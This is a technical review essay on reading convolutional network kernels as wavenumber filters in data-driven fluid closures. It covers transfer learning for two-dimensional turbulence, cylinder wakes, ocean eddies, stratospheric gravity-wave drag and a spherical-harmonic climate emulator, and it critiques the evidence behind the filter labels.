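N(ω, ψ) describes how the flow carries its own vorticity along. The forcing f stirs the fluid at a chosen wavenumber, r is the drag coefficient, and Re is the Reynolds number. An accurate solution needs a grid fine enough for the smallest eddies, up to 2,048 points on a side in these simulations. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Stable a posteriori LES of 2D turbulence using convolutional neural networks*, Guan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) made the grid eight times coarser in each direction and the time steps ten times longer, which reduces the number of values to compute by a factor of 8 × 8 × 10 = 640.

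The coarse grid loses the small eddies, and this harms the large ones too, because N multiplies one field by another. Waves at wavenumbers 70 and 71 are both too fine for a 128-point grid, yet

cos 70x · cos 71x = ½ cos x + ½ cos 141x,

and the cos x part spans the whole domain. Smoothing the exact equation therefore leaves an extra term,

Π = N(ω̄, ψ̄) − ⟨N(ω, ψ)⟩,

where the bars and the angle brackets both stand for smoothing onto the coarse grid. The second part of Π needs the full ω and ψ, so a closure has to estimate Π from ω̄ and ψ̄ alone.

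The extra viscosity in Smagorinsky's closure can only remove energy from the resolved flow. That is right on average, but in some places the small eddies transfer energy to the large ones, a process called backscatter. Guan and colleagues compared closures on decaying turbulence and found that the predictions of a refined version of Smagorinsky's formula had a correlation of 0.55 with the true Π, while those of a convolutional network had a correlation of 0.93.

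Comparing predictions with stored snapshots in this way is an offline test. In an online test, the network supplies Π to a running coarse simulation at every step, so its errors affect its own next input. A network can do well offline and still fail online. One of the networks that Guan and colleagues trained reached a correlation of 0.90 offline but produced noisy, unphysical flows from some starting conditions, while another, with a correlation of 0.92, ran stably from every starting condition they tried. Networks with too little training data were especially poor at predicting backscatter, which may have made the simulations unstable.

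### Six flows and one architecture

Subel and colleagues used the same kind of network. Its nine inner layers, numbered 2 to 10, have 4,096 kernels each. The input layer has 128 kernels and the output layer has 64, for a total of 37,056. Including biases, the network has 927,041 trainable parameters.

Subel, Guan and colleagues trained each network on 2,000 snapshots of a flow, far fewer than the 30,000 that Guan and colleagues needed for a stable simulation. In the study's preprint, *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure* (2022), they point out that their 2,000 snapshots are far apart in time and so repeat little of each other's information. At intervals of 1,000 time steps, collecting 2,000 snapshots requires a simulation of two million steps.

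In transfer learning, the base system is the flow that supplies the original training data, and the target system is the new flow. The researchers built three pairs of base and target systems. For each pair, they further trained selected layers of the base system's network on 200 snapshots of the target system, a tenth of the number used in the original training, and kept the other layers frozen.

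| Case | Base system | Target system | A poor layer to re-train | Online result with that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | decaying, Re 32,000 | forced at wavenumber 4, Re 10,000 | 10 | no better than without re-training |
| 2 | forced at wavenumber 4, Re 1,000 | same forcing, Re 100,000 | 7 | noticeably worse than with layer 2 |
| 3 | forced at wavenumber 25, Re 20,000 | forced at wavenumber 4, Re 20,000 | 10 | slightly worse than with layer 2 |

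The pairs differ at different scales. In Case 1, both the flow and Π change at all scales. In Case 2, the hundredfold rise in Reynolds number mostly adds small-scale structure, but the large scales of Π also change somewhat. In Case 3, Π gains large-scale structure while its small scales stay nearly the same.

### Which layer to re-train

Without re-training, all three base networks produced the wrong kinetic energy spectrum for the target flow, mainly at wavenumbers above 10. Re-training the best layers made the spectrum agree with the detailed simulation at almost every wavenumber. The result was nearly as good as that of a network trained from scratch on 2,000 snapshots of the target flow.

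Machine-learning researchers customarily re-trained the last layers. This practice comes from work on classifying photographs, where early layers seem to detect general features such as edges, while late layers depend more on the particular set of pictures. Turbulence researchers had adopted it with good results. Guan and colleagues, for instance, transferred a closure to a Reynolds number 16 times higher using one per cent of the original amount of data.

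Subel and colleagues tested the custom by re-training every inner layer, pair of inner layers and set of three, for a total of 129 choices per case. They did not include the input layer. They ranked the choices by offline correlation. Layer 2 was the best single layer in all three cases, and in Cases 2 and 3 it was the best choice overall. In Case 1, re-training layers 2 and 5 together worked best, but layer 2 alone closed most of the gap, leaving a small error beyond wavenumber 40.

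The choice of layer matters much more in some cases than in others. In Case 1, the offline correlation fell substantially as the re-trained layer moved deeper into the network, and re-training layer 10 brought no improvement online. In Case 3, the offline correlation fell in the same way, but re-training even layer 10 closed the gap online, so following the custom would have done little harm there.

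In Case 2, the correlation did not fall steadily with depth and was lowest at layer 7, not layer 10. Subel and colleagues attribute this to most of the change in Case 2 occurring at small scales, which deeper layers can also learn. This would explain why layer 10 does reasonably well, but not why layer 7 does worse.

The researchers suggest that the custom fails here because photographs often lack the broad, continuous range of scales found in turbulence. Results on photographs make this doubtful, because the best layers to re-train seem to depend more on how the data change than on whether they are photographs. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) re-trained image classifiers one block of layers at a time. When the new pictures were corrupted versions of the old ones, re-training only the first block beat re-training the whole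 network by almost 3 per cent on average. When the pictures stayed the same and the labels were reassigned, re-training only the last layer worked best.

By this standard, the turbulence cases look like changes of input. Jakhar and colleagues recovered the same leading formula for the subgrid terms at different Reynolds numbers, so the rule linking the resolved flow to Π probably stays much the same from base to target, while the flow itself changes. Early layers would then be the natural ones to adjust.

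### From 4,096 kernels to a few spectra

To find out what the re-trained layers had learned, Subel and colleagues took each kernel's Fourier transform on the 128×128 grid and grouped the 4,096 spectra of each layer with k-means clustering. The algorithm starts from a chosen number of trial spectra, called centres, and assigns each kernel's spectrum to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats the two steps until the groups stop changing. This reduces each layer to a handful of average spectra.

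The cluster centres for layers 2 and 10 of the base networks include clear low-pass and high-pass filters, as well as band-pass and Gabor filters. The preprint mentions only low-, band- and high-pass filters, and the published version adds the term "Gabor". The distinction between band-pass and Gabor filters is loose at this kernel size. Each centre is an average over hundreds of kernels, so it may look tidier than any one of them. The labels also don't show what training contributed, because there are no matching clusters from an untrained network to compare with.

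The clusters do not explain how a base network computes Π. The researchers say that understanding the whole network is still too hard, so the study focuses on the smaller question of how the network changes during re-training. In a university press release that appeared in Neuroscience News as *Scientific AI’s Black Box Is No Match for 200-Year-Old Method*, senior author Hassanzadeh said that the network does what a physicist might have tried, but that without the network "we did not know how to correctly combine these filters".

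The researchers ranked the kernels of a re-trained layer by how much each had changed, measured by the Frobenius norm of the difference between its Fourier transforms before and after re-training. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all 16,384 wavenumber pairs. By Parseval's theorem, it is exactly 128 times the Euclidean distance between the two sets of 25 weights, so the ranking would be the same without a Fourier transform. The transform is useful afterwards, for identifying what sort of filter a changed kernel has become.

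A few kernels changed far more than the others. Subel and colleagues connect this with "lazy training", a regime in which a network with many more weights than it needs can fit new data while most of its weights hardly change. This let them look closely at only the four most-changed kernels in each layer. However, ranking kernels by how much they changed doesn't account for later layers. A small change in a kernel whose channel has large weights in the next layer may affect the output more than a big change elsewhere.

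The last part of the method compares activation spectra. The researchers fed the same target-flow snapshots to the base network and to the versions with layer 2 or layer 10 re-trained, then took the Fourier transform of the last inner layer's activations, averaged over its 64 channels. They also compared spectra before and after ReLU to separate changes in the weighted sums from changes in which values ReLU sets to zero.

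### What re-training changed

Layer 2 gave the clearest results. In all three cases, its most-changed kernels had been nearly inactive in the base network, with low values across the whole transform. Re-training turned all but one of the twelve kernels shown into low-pass filters. The exception, the fourth most-changed kernel in Case 1, became a more complicated filter that affects the sign of the weighted sum and therefore what ReLU removes.

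In the example that Subel and colleagues plot, a new low-pass kernel in layer 2 changed the activation only at wavenumbers up to about 20. The spectra before and after ReLU coincided, so this change was essentially linear.

The limit of 20 is probably due more to the size of the kernel than to the flow, since a plain five-point average also loses most of its response by about that wavenumber. A single kernel this small could not distinguish the forcing at wavenumber 4 from eddies half as large.

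Re-training changed layer 10 in a less orderly way. Inactive or complicated kernels became other complicated kernels, often less coherent than before, though a few were recognisably band-pass or high-pass. In the plotted example, a new high-pass kernel changed the activation mainly at small scales, and ReLU contributed to the change.

The averaged activations fit this pattern. Re-training layer 2 changed the spectrum of the last inner layer, relative to the base network, at most wavenumbers, including the smallest. Re-training layer 10 hardly changed it at any scale in Case 1, or below wavenumber 10 in Cases 2 and 3. However, averaging over channels can hide changes, because the output layer filters and weights each channel differently.

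ReLU contributed significantly only in Case 1, where the choice of layer also mattered most. Interpreting the kernels as linear filters therefore gives the least complete explanation in that case.

### The explanation, step by step

Subel and colleagues conclude that layer 2 works and layer 10 fails because only layer 2 can learn new low-pass filters. Their argument has five steps, some better supported than others.

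1. The target system's Π differs from the base system's at large scales. The researchers measured this directly from the flow data, and it holds in all three cases, although in Case 2 most of the change is at small scales.
2. Re-training layer 2 changes the large scales of the last inner activations, and re-training layer 10 does not. They measured this too, as an average over channels.
3. Re-training produces new low-pass kernels in layer 2 but not in layer 10. This is an observation about the four most-changed kernels in each layer.
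4. The new low-pass kernels cause the improvement at large scales. This is an inference. The plotted example shows one kernel altering one activation, which then passes through many more kernels and ReLUs before it reaches the output.
5. Layer 10 fails for want of such kernels. This is also an inference, and it raises the further question of why layer 10 cannot learn them, since its kernels are the same size as those of layer 2 and can hold the same low-pass weights.

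An ablation could test the fourth step by copying only the few new low-pass kernels into the base network, leaving the other 4,000 or so in the layer unchanged, and measuring how much of the gap closes. If most of it stayed open, the many small changes in the remaining kernels would account for most of the gap. The study does not report this experiment.

Case 3 fits the fifth step poorly. Its Π changed at large scales and hardly at all at small ones, and re-training layer 10 barely changed the activations below wavenumber 10, so re-training that layer should have failed. The offline correlation was lower than with layer 2, but the coarse simulation's energy spectrum was nearly correct. This may partly be because the original errors in that spectrum were mostly above wavenumber 10. If so, the online test is a weak check on whether the large scales of Π are correct.

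There is also a simpler explanation, unrelated to scale, for why layer 10 does worse. A re-trained layer 10 can only recombine the outputs of the first nine layers, which were trained on the base flow, whereas a change in layer 2 alters the input of every later layer. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for idealised two-layer networks, where re-training the first layer can perfectly fit certain changes in the inputs that re-training the last layer cannot. Their proof does not involve a grid or wavenumbers. The Fourier analysis adds the finding that the new kernels in layer 2 are low-pass, which the proof does not predict.

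### Choosing a layer beforehand

Trying 129 combinations is expensive, especially if each needs an online test. Subel and colleagues therefore looked for a way to choose a layer before any re-training, and proposed the loss landscape. The loss is the mean squared error of the predicted Π. They feed target-system data to the base network, change the weights θ of the candidate layer and record

L(δ₁, δ₂) = loss with θ replaced by θ + δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂.

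Here v₁ and v₂ are two random directions, scaled to the length of θ, and δ₁ and δ₂ run from −2 to 2. The loss plotted over δ₁ and δ₂ forms a surface, which suggests that training will go well if it is low, smooth and bowl-shaped, or badly if it is high or jagged. The researchers repeated the test along the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, which are the leading eigenvectors of its matrix of second derivatives.

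The surfaces for layer 2 (layers 2 and 5 in Case 1) were smooth and much lower than those for the deepest layers. Consistent with this, re-training layer 2 reduced the loss faster than re-training layer 6 or 10 in all three cases.

It is less clear that the surface predicts this. At δ₁ = δ₂ = 0 the network is the base network, so within each case the surfaces for all layers have the same height at the centre. A low surface means that the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from the centre. But re-training depends on finding a direction in which the loss falls, and a random direction will rarely be one. A layer with no influence on the output would have a perfectly flat surface and be useless to re-train. The plot also covers a very wide range. At its edges the random part is at least twice as large as the trained weights, whereas in lazy training most weights hardly move.

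The comparison was also an easy one, between layers already known to be good and the deepest layers. Case 2 is a harder test because a useful method would have to identify layer 7 in particular as a poor choice. Lee and colleagues tried criteria based on the gradient of the loss, which directly measures how fast the loss can fall when a layer's weights change. Re-training the layers with the largest relative gradients worked better than re-training the whole network, but not as well as picking the best layers by hand.

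Subel and colleagues also appeal to spectral bias, and suggest that the fast-converging layer 2 learns large scales and the slower layer 10 learns small ones. This extends the idea considerably, because spectral bias concerns the order in which a whole network learns, not differences in what its layers learn. They acknowledge that there is no complete theory of which layers learn which scales.

Their recommended procedure for a new problem combines the two kinds of analysis. Before re-training, the user compares the spectra of the two systems to see which scales have changed, and computes loss landscapes to choose a layer to re-train. After re-training, the user checks whether the activations have changed at those scales and whether the kernels that changed most are filters of the matching kind. These checks could reveal a bad choice of layer, but if the re-trained network performs well,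 they can't show that the new filters are the reason.

The researchers expect some or all of their findings to be specific to the three cases, this network design and subgrid modelling. All six flows are periodic in both directions, which suits Fourier waves. Flows with walls need other functions, such as Chebyshev polynomials or wavelets. The group's conference abstract *Explainable transfer learning for data-driven closure modeling of Rayleigh-Benard turbulence across parameters* describes an extension to convection that uses both Fourier waves and Chebyshev polynomials, and less than 5 per cent of the data for re-training. Darman and colleagues later found the same classes of filter in their ocean network, but they re-trained only layer 2, so their results do not show whether re-training another layer would have worked as well.

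## The same analysis on wakes, ocean eddies, gravity waves and weather

Researchers have examined kernels from networks that predict the wake of a cylinder, the effect of small ocean eddies and the drag of waves in the stratosphere, and found much the same classes of filter in each. This is what we would expect if convolutional networks solve fluid problems with a handful of standard filters, though part of the agreement comes from how small the kernels are.

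### Kernels in a cylinder wake

Lee and You (2019) interpreted a flow network's kernels as wavenumber filters before Subel and colleagues did so in their turbulence study. In *Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network System*, they trained a network to predict the flow behind a cylinder, where vortices break away and drift downstream. The network's 16 input fields are three velocity components and the pressure at four successive moments, and its outputs are the same four quantities one step later. Because the flow is three-dimensional, each kernel is a 3×3×3 cube of weights. Lee and You trained the network at Reynolds numbers of 300, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 and tested it at 400 and 3,900.

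For each of the three directions, they split a kernel into nine rows of three weights, took the Fourier transform of each row and added the results. The total is the kernel's response to waves that vary only along that direction. They plotted this response for 16 of the next layer's 2,560 kernels, those that connect the input fields to its strongest channel. They describe the kernels as low-pass, high-pass, band-pass and band-stop filters. A band-stop filter removes a middle range of scales and keeps the rest. One example is the kernel [1, 0, 1]/2, whose transfer function is cos θ. Among the plotted kernels, those for the latest streamwise and cross-stream velocities were band-stop filters, while the others passed all wavenumbers about equally.

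A three-point kernel can hardly be anything else. Adding the nine rows leaves three numbers, a, b and c, and the squared magnitude of their transform is

|W(θ)|² = a² + b² + c² + 2b(a + c) cos θ + 2ac cos 2θ.

This is a quadratic in cos θ, like the transfer function of a symmetric five-point kernel. From the largest scale to the finest, it can fall (low-pass), rise (high-pass), have one hump (band-pass), have one dip (band-stop) or stay flat. Any three numbers would give one of the classes that Lee and You list, so the list itself provides no information about wakes. The class that a particular input field gets could still be informative.

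The curves also leave out much of each kernel. Consider the square

[1, 0, −1; 0, 0, 0; −1, 0, 1]/4,

placed in the middle slice of a 3×3×3 kernel. It estimates how the slope in one direction changes along another, and it responds strongly to diagonal waves. But every row and column adds up to zero, so all three of its curves are zero at every wavenumber, and the kernel would look inactive.

Lee and You wanted to explain how one set of kernels can handle flows with different length scales. They found that the same channels respond to similar structures at Reynolds numbers of 400 and 3,900, with finer detail at 3,900, and concluded that the layers carry wavenumber information through the network. Almost any kernel does this, because convolution leaves the frequency of a wave unchanged, so it doesn't explain why the predictions are accurate. The predictions were less accurate at 3,900 than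 at 400 just behind the cylinder, where the flow often stretches and tilts vortices. A linear filter cannot compute stretching and tilting, which are products of vorticity and velocity gradients.

Earlier researchers had therefore already taken the basic step of transforming a flow network's kernels and naming the filters. The later researchers around Hassanzadeh added the sorting of whole layers, the Fourier expression for ReLU and the comparison of kernels before and after re-training.

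### Filter classes in the ocean and the stratosphere

Darman and colleagues used a model ocean with two stacked layers of rotating fluid. In their base case, the eddies look much the same in every direction, so the flow is isotropic. Another case has larger eddies, and the remaining two have jets, long bands of current that make the flow anisotropic. They trained a separate network for each case, using 40,000 samples from it.

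The spectra of these flows differ at both large and small scales. Yet when Darman and colleagues clustered the 4,096 kernels of layer 2, they found low-pass, Gabor and high-pass filters in all four cases. They accept that the classes alone do not distinguish one physical system from another.

The most likely difference for kernels trained on jets would be a preferred orientation, because a jet varies slowly along its length and quickly across it. On a map of the peak of each kernel's transform, most peaks were at the centre or in the corners, which correspond to the largest scales and the finest chequerboard. Gabor filters were rarer and had no dominant orientation. However, the mapped networks all started from the weights of the eddy case, and only one layer was re-trained on jet data. Mapping a network trained on jets from the start would test orientation more fairly.

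A one-dimensional version of the problem arises in the stratosphere. Above the equator, the wind there turns from westerly to easterly and back in about 28 months, a cycle called the quasi-biennial oscillation. Gravity waves, ripples in the air driven by buoyancy, help sustain it. Many of these waves are too small for climate models to resolve, so the models need a closure for the waves' drag on the wind.

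In *Explainable Offline-Online Training of Neural Networks for Parameterizations* (2023, published in *Geophysical Research Letters* in 2024), Pahlavan, Hassanzadeh and Alexander trained such a closure for a single column of air. The network predicts the drag at every height from the wind profile. It has 12 layers of five-point kernels, with 15 channels in each hidden layer. The column has 37 points, so a kernel's transform can peak at any whole wavenumber from 0 to 18. The researchers labelled each kernel by that peak.

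The most common peak was at wavenumber 0 (low-pass), followed by 18 (high-pass), then 5 and 13 (both band-pass). These four wavenumbers accounted for about 65 per cent of all kernels, and 0 and 18 alone for about 45 per cent. The rest were spread over the other fifteen wavenumbers.

| Study | What the network predicts | Kernel | Classes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and You | next state of a cylinder wake | 3×3×3 | low-pass, high-pass, band-pass, band-stop |
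| Subel and colleagues | subgrid term in two-dimensional turbulence | 5×5 | low-pass, high-pass, band-pass, Gabor |
| Darman and colleagues | subgrid forcing in a two-layer ocean | 5×5 | low-pass, high-pass, Gabor |
| Pahlavan and colleagues | gravity-wave drag in a column of air | 5 | low-pass, high-pass, band-pass |

The classes recur across the four studies, but the studies counted them differently. One plotted single kernels, two averaged clusters, and one averaged kernels with the same peak. Their lists also differ partly in wording, since "Gabor" and "band-pass" filters are hard to tell apart at this kernel size. Three of the four studies come from overlapping research groups that used similar networks.

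In the conference abstract *Explainable deep learning for fluid dynamics using a Fourier-wavelet analysis framework*, Hassanzadeh, Chattopadhyay and colleagues list turbulence, convection, weather forecasting and gravity waves, and make the broader claim that in many such applications millions of learned parameters reduce to a few classes of known filters. "Reduce" overstates what the published studies did. They simplified the description of the kernels, but nobody could rebuild a network from the class labels, because these leave out the phase, the height of each curve and the way the channels add up. One could test the stronger claim by replacing every kernel with the average of its class and checking whether the network still works. The group's other abstract, *Explainable transfer learning for data-driven closure modeling of Rayleigh-Benard turbulence across parameters*, reports a convection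 closure that carries over to new conditions but names no filter classes.

### What re-training does to the filters

Comparing a kernel with its earlier version is more informative than comparing class lists, because the network and its channels stay the same. Darman and colleagues applied their eddy-trained network to the three other flows. Activation spectra were lower than on the original flow, starting in the early layers, and the output spectrum was lower than that of the true subgrid forcing.

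A different flow should produce somewhat different activations, so a low spectrum in a hidden layer is not in itself an error, but the shortfall in the output is. In the upper ocean layer, the correlation between prediction and truth did not reveal this shortfall and stayed close to that of a network trained on the target flow. Correlation ignores overall size, so a prediction that is half as large as the truth at every point still has a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore recommend comparing the spectra as well. The difference between the predicted and true spectra was clearly larger on the unfamiliar flows in both ocean layers.

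They then re-trained layer 2, the only layer they tried, with 2 or 10 per cent of the target data. The activations rose, slightly at first and more clearly in later layers. The output spectrum moved closer to the true spectrum, and more so with 10 per cent of the data than with 2.

Some layer 2 kernels kept their peak at the same wavenumber, and that peak became higher on average. In the others, the peak moved, often towards larger scales. Because the later layers were frozen and could not compensate, a higher peak sends a stronger signal to them.

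Random changes to the weights could explain part of the rise. They increase the average squared height of the transform, because unrelated changes add to the square more often than they subtract from it. The mean ratio of new to old height is especially sensitive to kernels that started out weak. Random changes of the same size would provide a baseline. Another check would be to multiply all the weights of layer 2 by one fitted constant. If that closed most of the gap, the base network would have needed more amplification in general, not large-scale filters in particular.

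In simulations, re-training improved the kinetic energy spectrum for two of the three target flows. For the third, the eddy-trained network did equally well without re-training, and both networks did better than a simulation with no closure. Darman and colleagues think the ocean model's own damping of the finest scales may hide some of the improvement.

Pahlavan and colleagues re-trained because they had too little data, not because the physics had changed. A network trained on 100 years of simulated wind and drag predicted the drag with a relative error of 3 per cent and produced a realistic oscillation for 1,000 years. One trained on 18 consecutive months, less than one full cycle of the oscillation, had an error of 32 per cent, and its oscillation soon became unrealistic.

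Ensemble Kalman inversion, a method that needs no gradients, repaired the second network. It ran 200 copies of the model with slightly different weights, compared the resulting winds with the true ones, and updated the weights accordingly. The comparison used 85 long-term statistics of the wind and no new drag data. Matching only the period and amplitude had not been enough, because some wrong oscillations matched both, including one that travelled upwards instead of downwards. Re-training layers 2 and 11 worked as well as re-training all the layers, and the oscillation became realistic again.

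The counts of the four common filter types in these two layers also moved closer to those of the network trained on 100 years. The researchers suggest that re-training turned ineffective kernels into more useful ones. But each layer has only 225 kernels. If a quarter of them belong to one type, chance alone would shift that share by about three percentage points, even between networks trained on the same data. The re-trained network still got the frequency of very large drag values wrong, so a closure can be only partly right even when its filter counts look right.

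Ensemble Kalman inversion failed when it began from random weights, because more than 95 per cent of the copies broke down in each round. For future work, Pahlavan and colleagues suggest starting from low-pass, high-pass and band-pass kernels instead, which would test the filters more directly. If this succeeded where random kernels of the same strength failed, the filter classes would affect the result as well as describe the kernels.

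### Wind at one height, drag at another

The gravity-wave study connects filters to physics more closely than the others do. A wave rises more slowly where the wind is close to the wave's own speed, so it loses more momentum there, and it breaks at the height where the two speeds are equal. The drag at a given height therefore depends on the local wind, and also on all the winds below, because a wave that breaks lower down does not reach that height. Pahlavan and colleagues link the high-pass kernels to the local effect, and the low-pass kernels, which average over a range of heights, to the non-local effect of the winds below.

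This interpretation confuses the scale that a kernel passes with the distance over which it carries information. A five-point kernel covers five of the 37 heights whatever its label. Information travels further only because the layers are stacked, and twelve layers can carry it at most two-thirds of the way from the bottom of the column to the top. For example, the kernel [0, 0, 0, 0, 1] copies the value from two points away. Its transfer function has a magnitude of 1 at every wavenumber, so it is neither low-pass nor high-pass, yet twelve such layers carry a value across 24 heights.

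The waves come from below, so the drag at one height depends on the winds below it and not on those above. Reversing a kernel that draws on lower heights makes it draw on higher ones, but does not change the magnitude of its transform. Labels based on magnitude therefore cannot show whether a network has learned that the waves travel upwards. The phase would show this for a single kernel. Pahlavan and colleagues say that a deeper analysis needs both the real and imaginary parts of the transform, and that the layers and the nonlinearity obscure the role of any one kernel.

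A more direct test would change the wind at one height and record how the predicted drag changes at every height. If the network has learned the physics, the predicted drag should change at that height and above it, but hardly at all below it.

### Layers that store a multiplier for each wavenumber

Small kernels have coarse transfer functions because a few weights determine the response at every wavenumber. A Fourier neural operator avoids this by learning the transfer function itself. Its layer takes the Fourier transform of each input channel, multiplies every wavenumber by its own learned numbers, and transforms the result back to the grid. In the common design it then adds a weighted sum of the original channels at each point and applies a nonlinear function σ:

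y_j = σ( F⁻¹[ Σ_i R_ji(k) x̂_i(k) ] + Σ_i A_ji x_i + b_j ).

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The multipliers R_ji(k) have the same role as the transfer functions W_ji(k) of an ordinary layer, but training sets each one separately.

This is equivalent to convolution with a kernel as wide as the whole domain. The layer can keep wavenumber 10 and remove wavenumber 11, which no five-point kernel can do. A plot of R_ji(k) also avoids the problem with padded plots, because its neighbouring values are separate parameters.

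Such a plot shows only part of the layer. Suppose a one-channel layer has A = 1, and R(k) is −1 for large scales and 0 for small ones. A plot of R alone shows a low-pass filter, but the two paths add up to 0 at large scales and 1 at small ones, so the layer is high-pass. Many versions also set R to zero above some cutoff to save parameters, so a low-pass shape may come from the design rather than from training.

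Separate multipliers are also harder to interpret at wavenumbers that are weak in the data. The training signal for R_ji(k) is proportional to the amount of wavenumber k in the input, so if the data contain very little of it, the multiplier may stay close to its random starting value. In a small kernel, all wavenumbers share the same few weights, so the well-represented wavenumbers would still determine the response at the weak ones.

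Fourier neural operators have also been applied to the ocean closure problem. In *Robust Ocean Subgrid-Scale Parameterizations Using Fourier Neural Operators*, Mangeleer and Louppe report that their operators compare well with other approaches in accuracy and in generalising to new conditions. With such a closure, researchers could check which scales a network uses without the blur that a 5×5 kernel imposes.

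### Cutting a spectral filter a thousandfold

*Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large model needs few of these multipliers. ACE2.5-ERA5 is a network that advances the state of the global atmosphere one day at a time. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the weather since 1940.

On a sphere, spherical harmonics replace the Fourier waves, and a total wavenumber l measures how fine a pattern is. At one-degree resolution there are 180 values of l. Each filter has a separate matrix of multipliers for each value and applies it to patterns of every orientation at that scale. These filters can therefore be low-pass, band-pass or high-pass. Unlike the multiplier of an edge-detecting kernel, however, none of their multipliers can be strong for north–south stripes and weak for east–west ones.

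The network has 512 channels. A full filter would need 512 × 512 × 180 numbers, or about 47 million complex parameters. McGibbon and colleagues made two cuts:

- Before the filter, a linear map compresses the 512 channels to 64, and another map expands them again afterwards. This leaves 64 × 64 × 180 = 737,280 parameters.
- The 64 channels form 16 groups of four, and the filter mixes channels only within a group. This leaves 16 × 4 × 4 × 180 = 46,080.

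The filter is then 1,024 times smaller than a full filter of the same width. The earlier model, ACE2-ERA5, had 384 channels, so each of its filters had about 27 million parameters. It also differed in its time step, training loss and use of random noise, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the cuts.

For a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained the new design with full filters, which gave it 800 million parameters in total, against 46 million for the small version. The two matched in long-term average climate and in the accuracy of weather forecasts, but the small version had a more accurate spread of forecasts. Because the model includes random noise, repeated runs give a range of forecasts, and their spread should equal the typical error. The spread was 12 to 31 per cent too narrow over the first five days with full filters, but within 4 per cent of the correct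 value from day 3 with small ones. McGibbon and colleagues think the larger version had probably overfitted its training data, though they did not test whether stopping its training earlier would have helped.

The exact width mattered little. Whether the model compressed the channels to a half, a quarter, an eighth or a sixteenth, the error in average temperature stayed within 0.02 K of the chosen model's 0.24 K, and forecast errors differed by less than 3 per cent. The narrowest version did somewhat worse in 81-year simulations, with a temperature error of 0.137 K instead of 0.109 K.

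The redundancy lay in the pairings between channels. A full filter holds 262,144 transfer functions, one for each pair of channels, while the small one holds 256. Both cover all 180 wavenumbers, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could work with coarser control over scale. One could test this by forcing each transfer function to be smooth, for example by describing it with five numbers instead of 180. If the model stayed accurate, the broad filters of five-point kernels might be enough for such a model.

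The result also concerns what a network can learn when its filters are small from the start, so it doesn't show that 99.9 per cent of the multipliers could be deleted from a trained full-size model without harm. The rest of the small network could adapt during training, and its other layers still mix all 512 channels at each point on the globe. Lee and You found similar redundancy in their wake network. Many of its channels contained similar flow structures, and its predictions were no worse with fewer channels.

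The cut makes the filters much easier to read. The model has eight blocks with one filter each and 2,048 curves in total, half the number of kernels in a single hidden layer of the ocean network. But the individual curves are not unique, because no nonlinear step separates the compressing map from the filter. One can mix the four channels of a group and undo the mixture in the filter without changing any output, so only the combined effect of the filter and the maps around it has a fixed meaning.

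Most of the remaining parameters, about 33 million of the 46 million, are in a learned map of the globe rather than in the filters. The map gives the network information about each location, so the model can treat the Andes differently from the Pacific. A filter that acts the same way everywhere cannot do this by itself.

One of the model's known faults would also be hard to find in its filters. McGibbon and colleagues repeated their historical simulations with carbon dioxide held at its 1940 level, while sea temperatures still rose as observed. The warming trend for 1980 to 2019 fell to roughly half of the real one. The drop is too large to be physical, since a warmer ocean should still warm the land. They conclude that the model uses carbon dioxide as a shortcut for predicting how warm the land should be. Carbon dioxide enters the model as a single global value, so on its own it has no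 spatial structure for a filter to select.

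## Whether the filter labels show what training did

The same few classes of filter appear in networks for wakes, oceans and the stratosphere, but a filter's class is not enough to show what the network learned. A kernel that looks low-pass might have looked that way before training began, or the network's output might not depend on its being low-pass. In either case, the label would not show that training taught the network to select large scales.

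### Labels on untrained kernels

Before training, software fills every kernel with independent random numbers. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) analyses these kernels as short random arrays padded with zeros, to find out how much aliasing an untrained layer produces. Untrained kernels also give a baseline for filter labels, and the three-point kernel is small enough that its baseline can be worked out completely.

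Let the outer weights u and v and the centre weight w be independent draws from one Gaussian with mean zero. Write a = u + v and b = u − v. The squared magnitude of the transfer function is then

|W(θ)|² = (a² − b²) cos²θ + 2wa cos θ + w² + b².

This is a parabola in cos θ, which runs from 1 at the largest scale to −1 at the Nyquist limit. If a² ≥ b², the parabola opens upwards or is a straight line, so its highest point is at one end of the range. If a² < b², it opens downwards from a top at cos θ = wa/(b² − a²), and this top lies inside the range only if |wa| < b² − a². The peak is therefore exactly at θ = 0 or θ = π when

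a² ≥ b² or |wa| ≥ b² − a².

The first condition alone holds half the time. Since a² − b² = 4uv, it only requires the two outer weights to have the same sign, so the one-half applies to any independent weights distributed symmetrically around zero. For Gaussian weights, integrating over all directions in the space of the three weights gives the share that meets either condition:

(2/π) ∫₀^{π/2} √(m/(1 + m)) dφ ≈ 0.60, with m = cos²φ + (sin φ cos φ)/√2.

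The largest-peak rule labels about 30 per cent of random three-point kernels low-pass, 30 per cent high-pass and 40 per cent band-pass. The sign of wa determines whether a kernel's response is larger at the lowest or the highest frequency. None of the studies cited here reports these percentages, but anyone can check them by drawing a few thousand random kernels.

There is no equally short formula for 5×5 kernels, but the same effect occurs. At four points of the frequency plane (the centre, the corner and the midpoints of the two kinds of edge), every exponential in the transform equals 1 or −1, so W is real. Elsewhere it is complex. The average of |W|² over random kernels is the same everywhere, but |W|² varies more where W is real. It exceeds four times the average in 4.6 per cent of draws there, against about 1.8 per cent at a typical complex point. The highest peak therefore falls on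 the four special points more often than it would if all points were equally likely. By symmetry, |W|² also has zero slope at these points, so a broad peak around one of them has its maximum exactly there and adds to a single pixel of a histogram.

The peaks of the ocean kernels of Darman and colleagues cluster at the centre and corners of the frequency plane. Random kernels would produce some of that pattern, but measuring how much would require running the same code on untrained weights. Neither the ocean article nor the turbulence article by Subel and colleagues reports such a baseline in its main text. Both groups have published their code, so the comparison would take little work.

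Comparison with random kernels could also strengthen the case that training shaped the filters. Changing the sign of every second column of a kernel moves its spectral peak from the centre to the midpoint of an edge, and the altered kernel is as likely to be drawn at random as the original. Random kernels therefore peak at each edge midpoint as often as at the centre. Darman and colleagues mention only the centre and the corners. If far fewer trained kernels peak at the edge midpoints than at the centre, training must have caused the difference, and that difference would be better evidence of learning than the large number of peaks at the centre.

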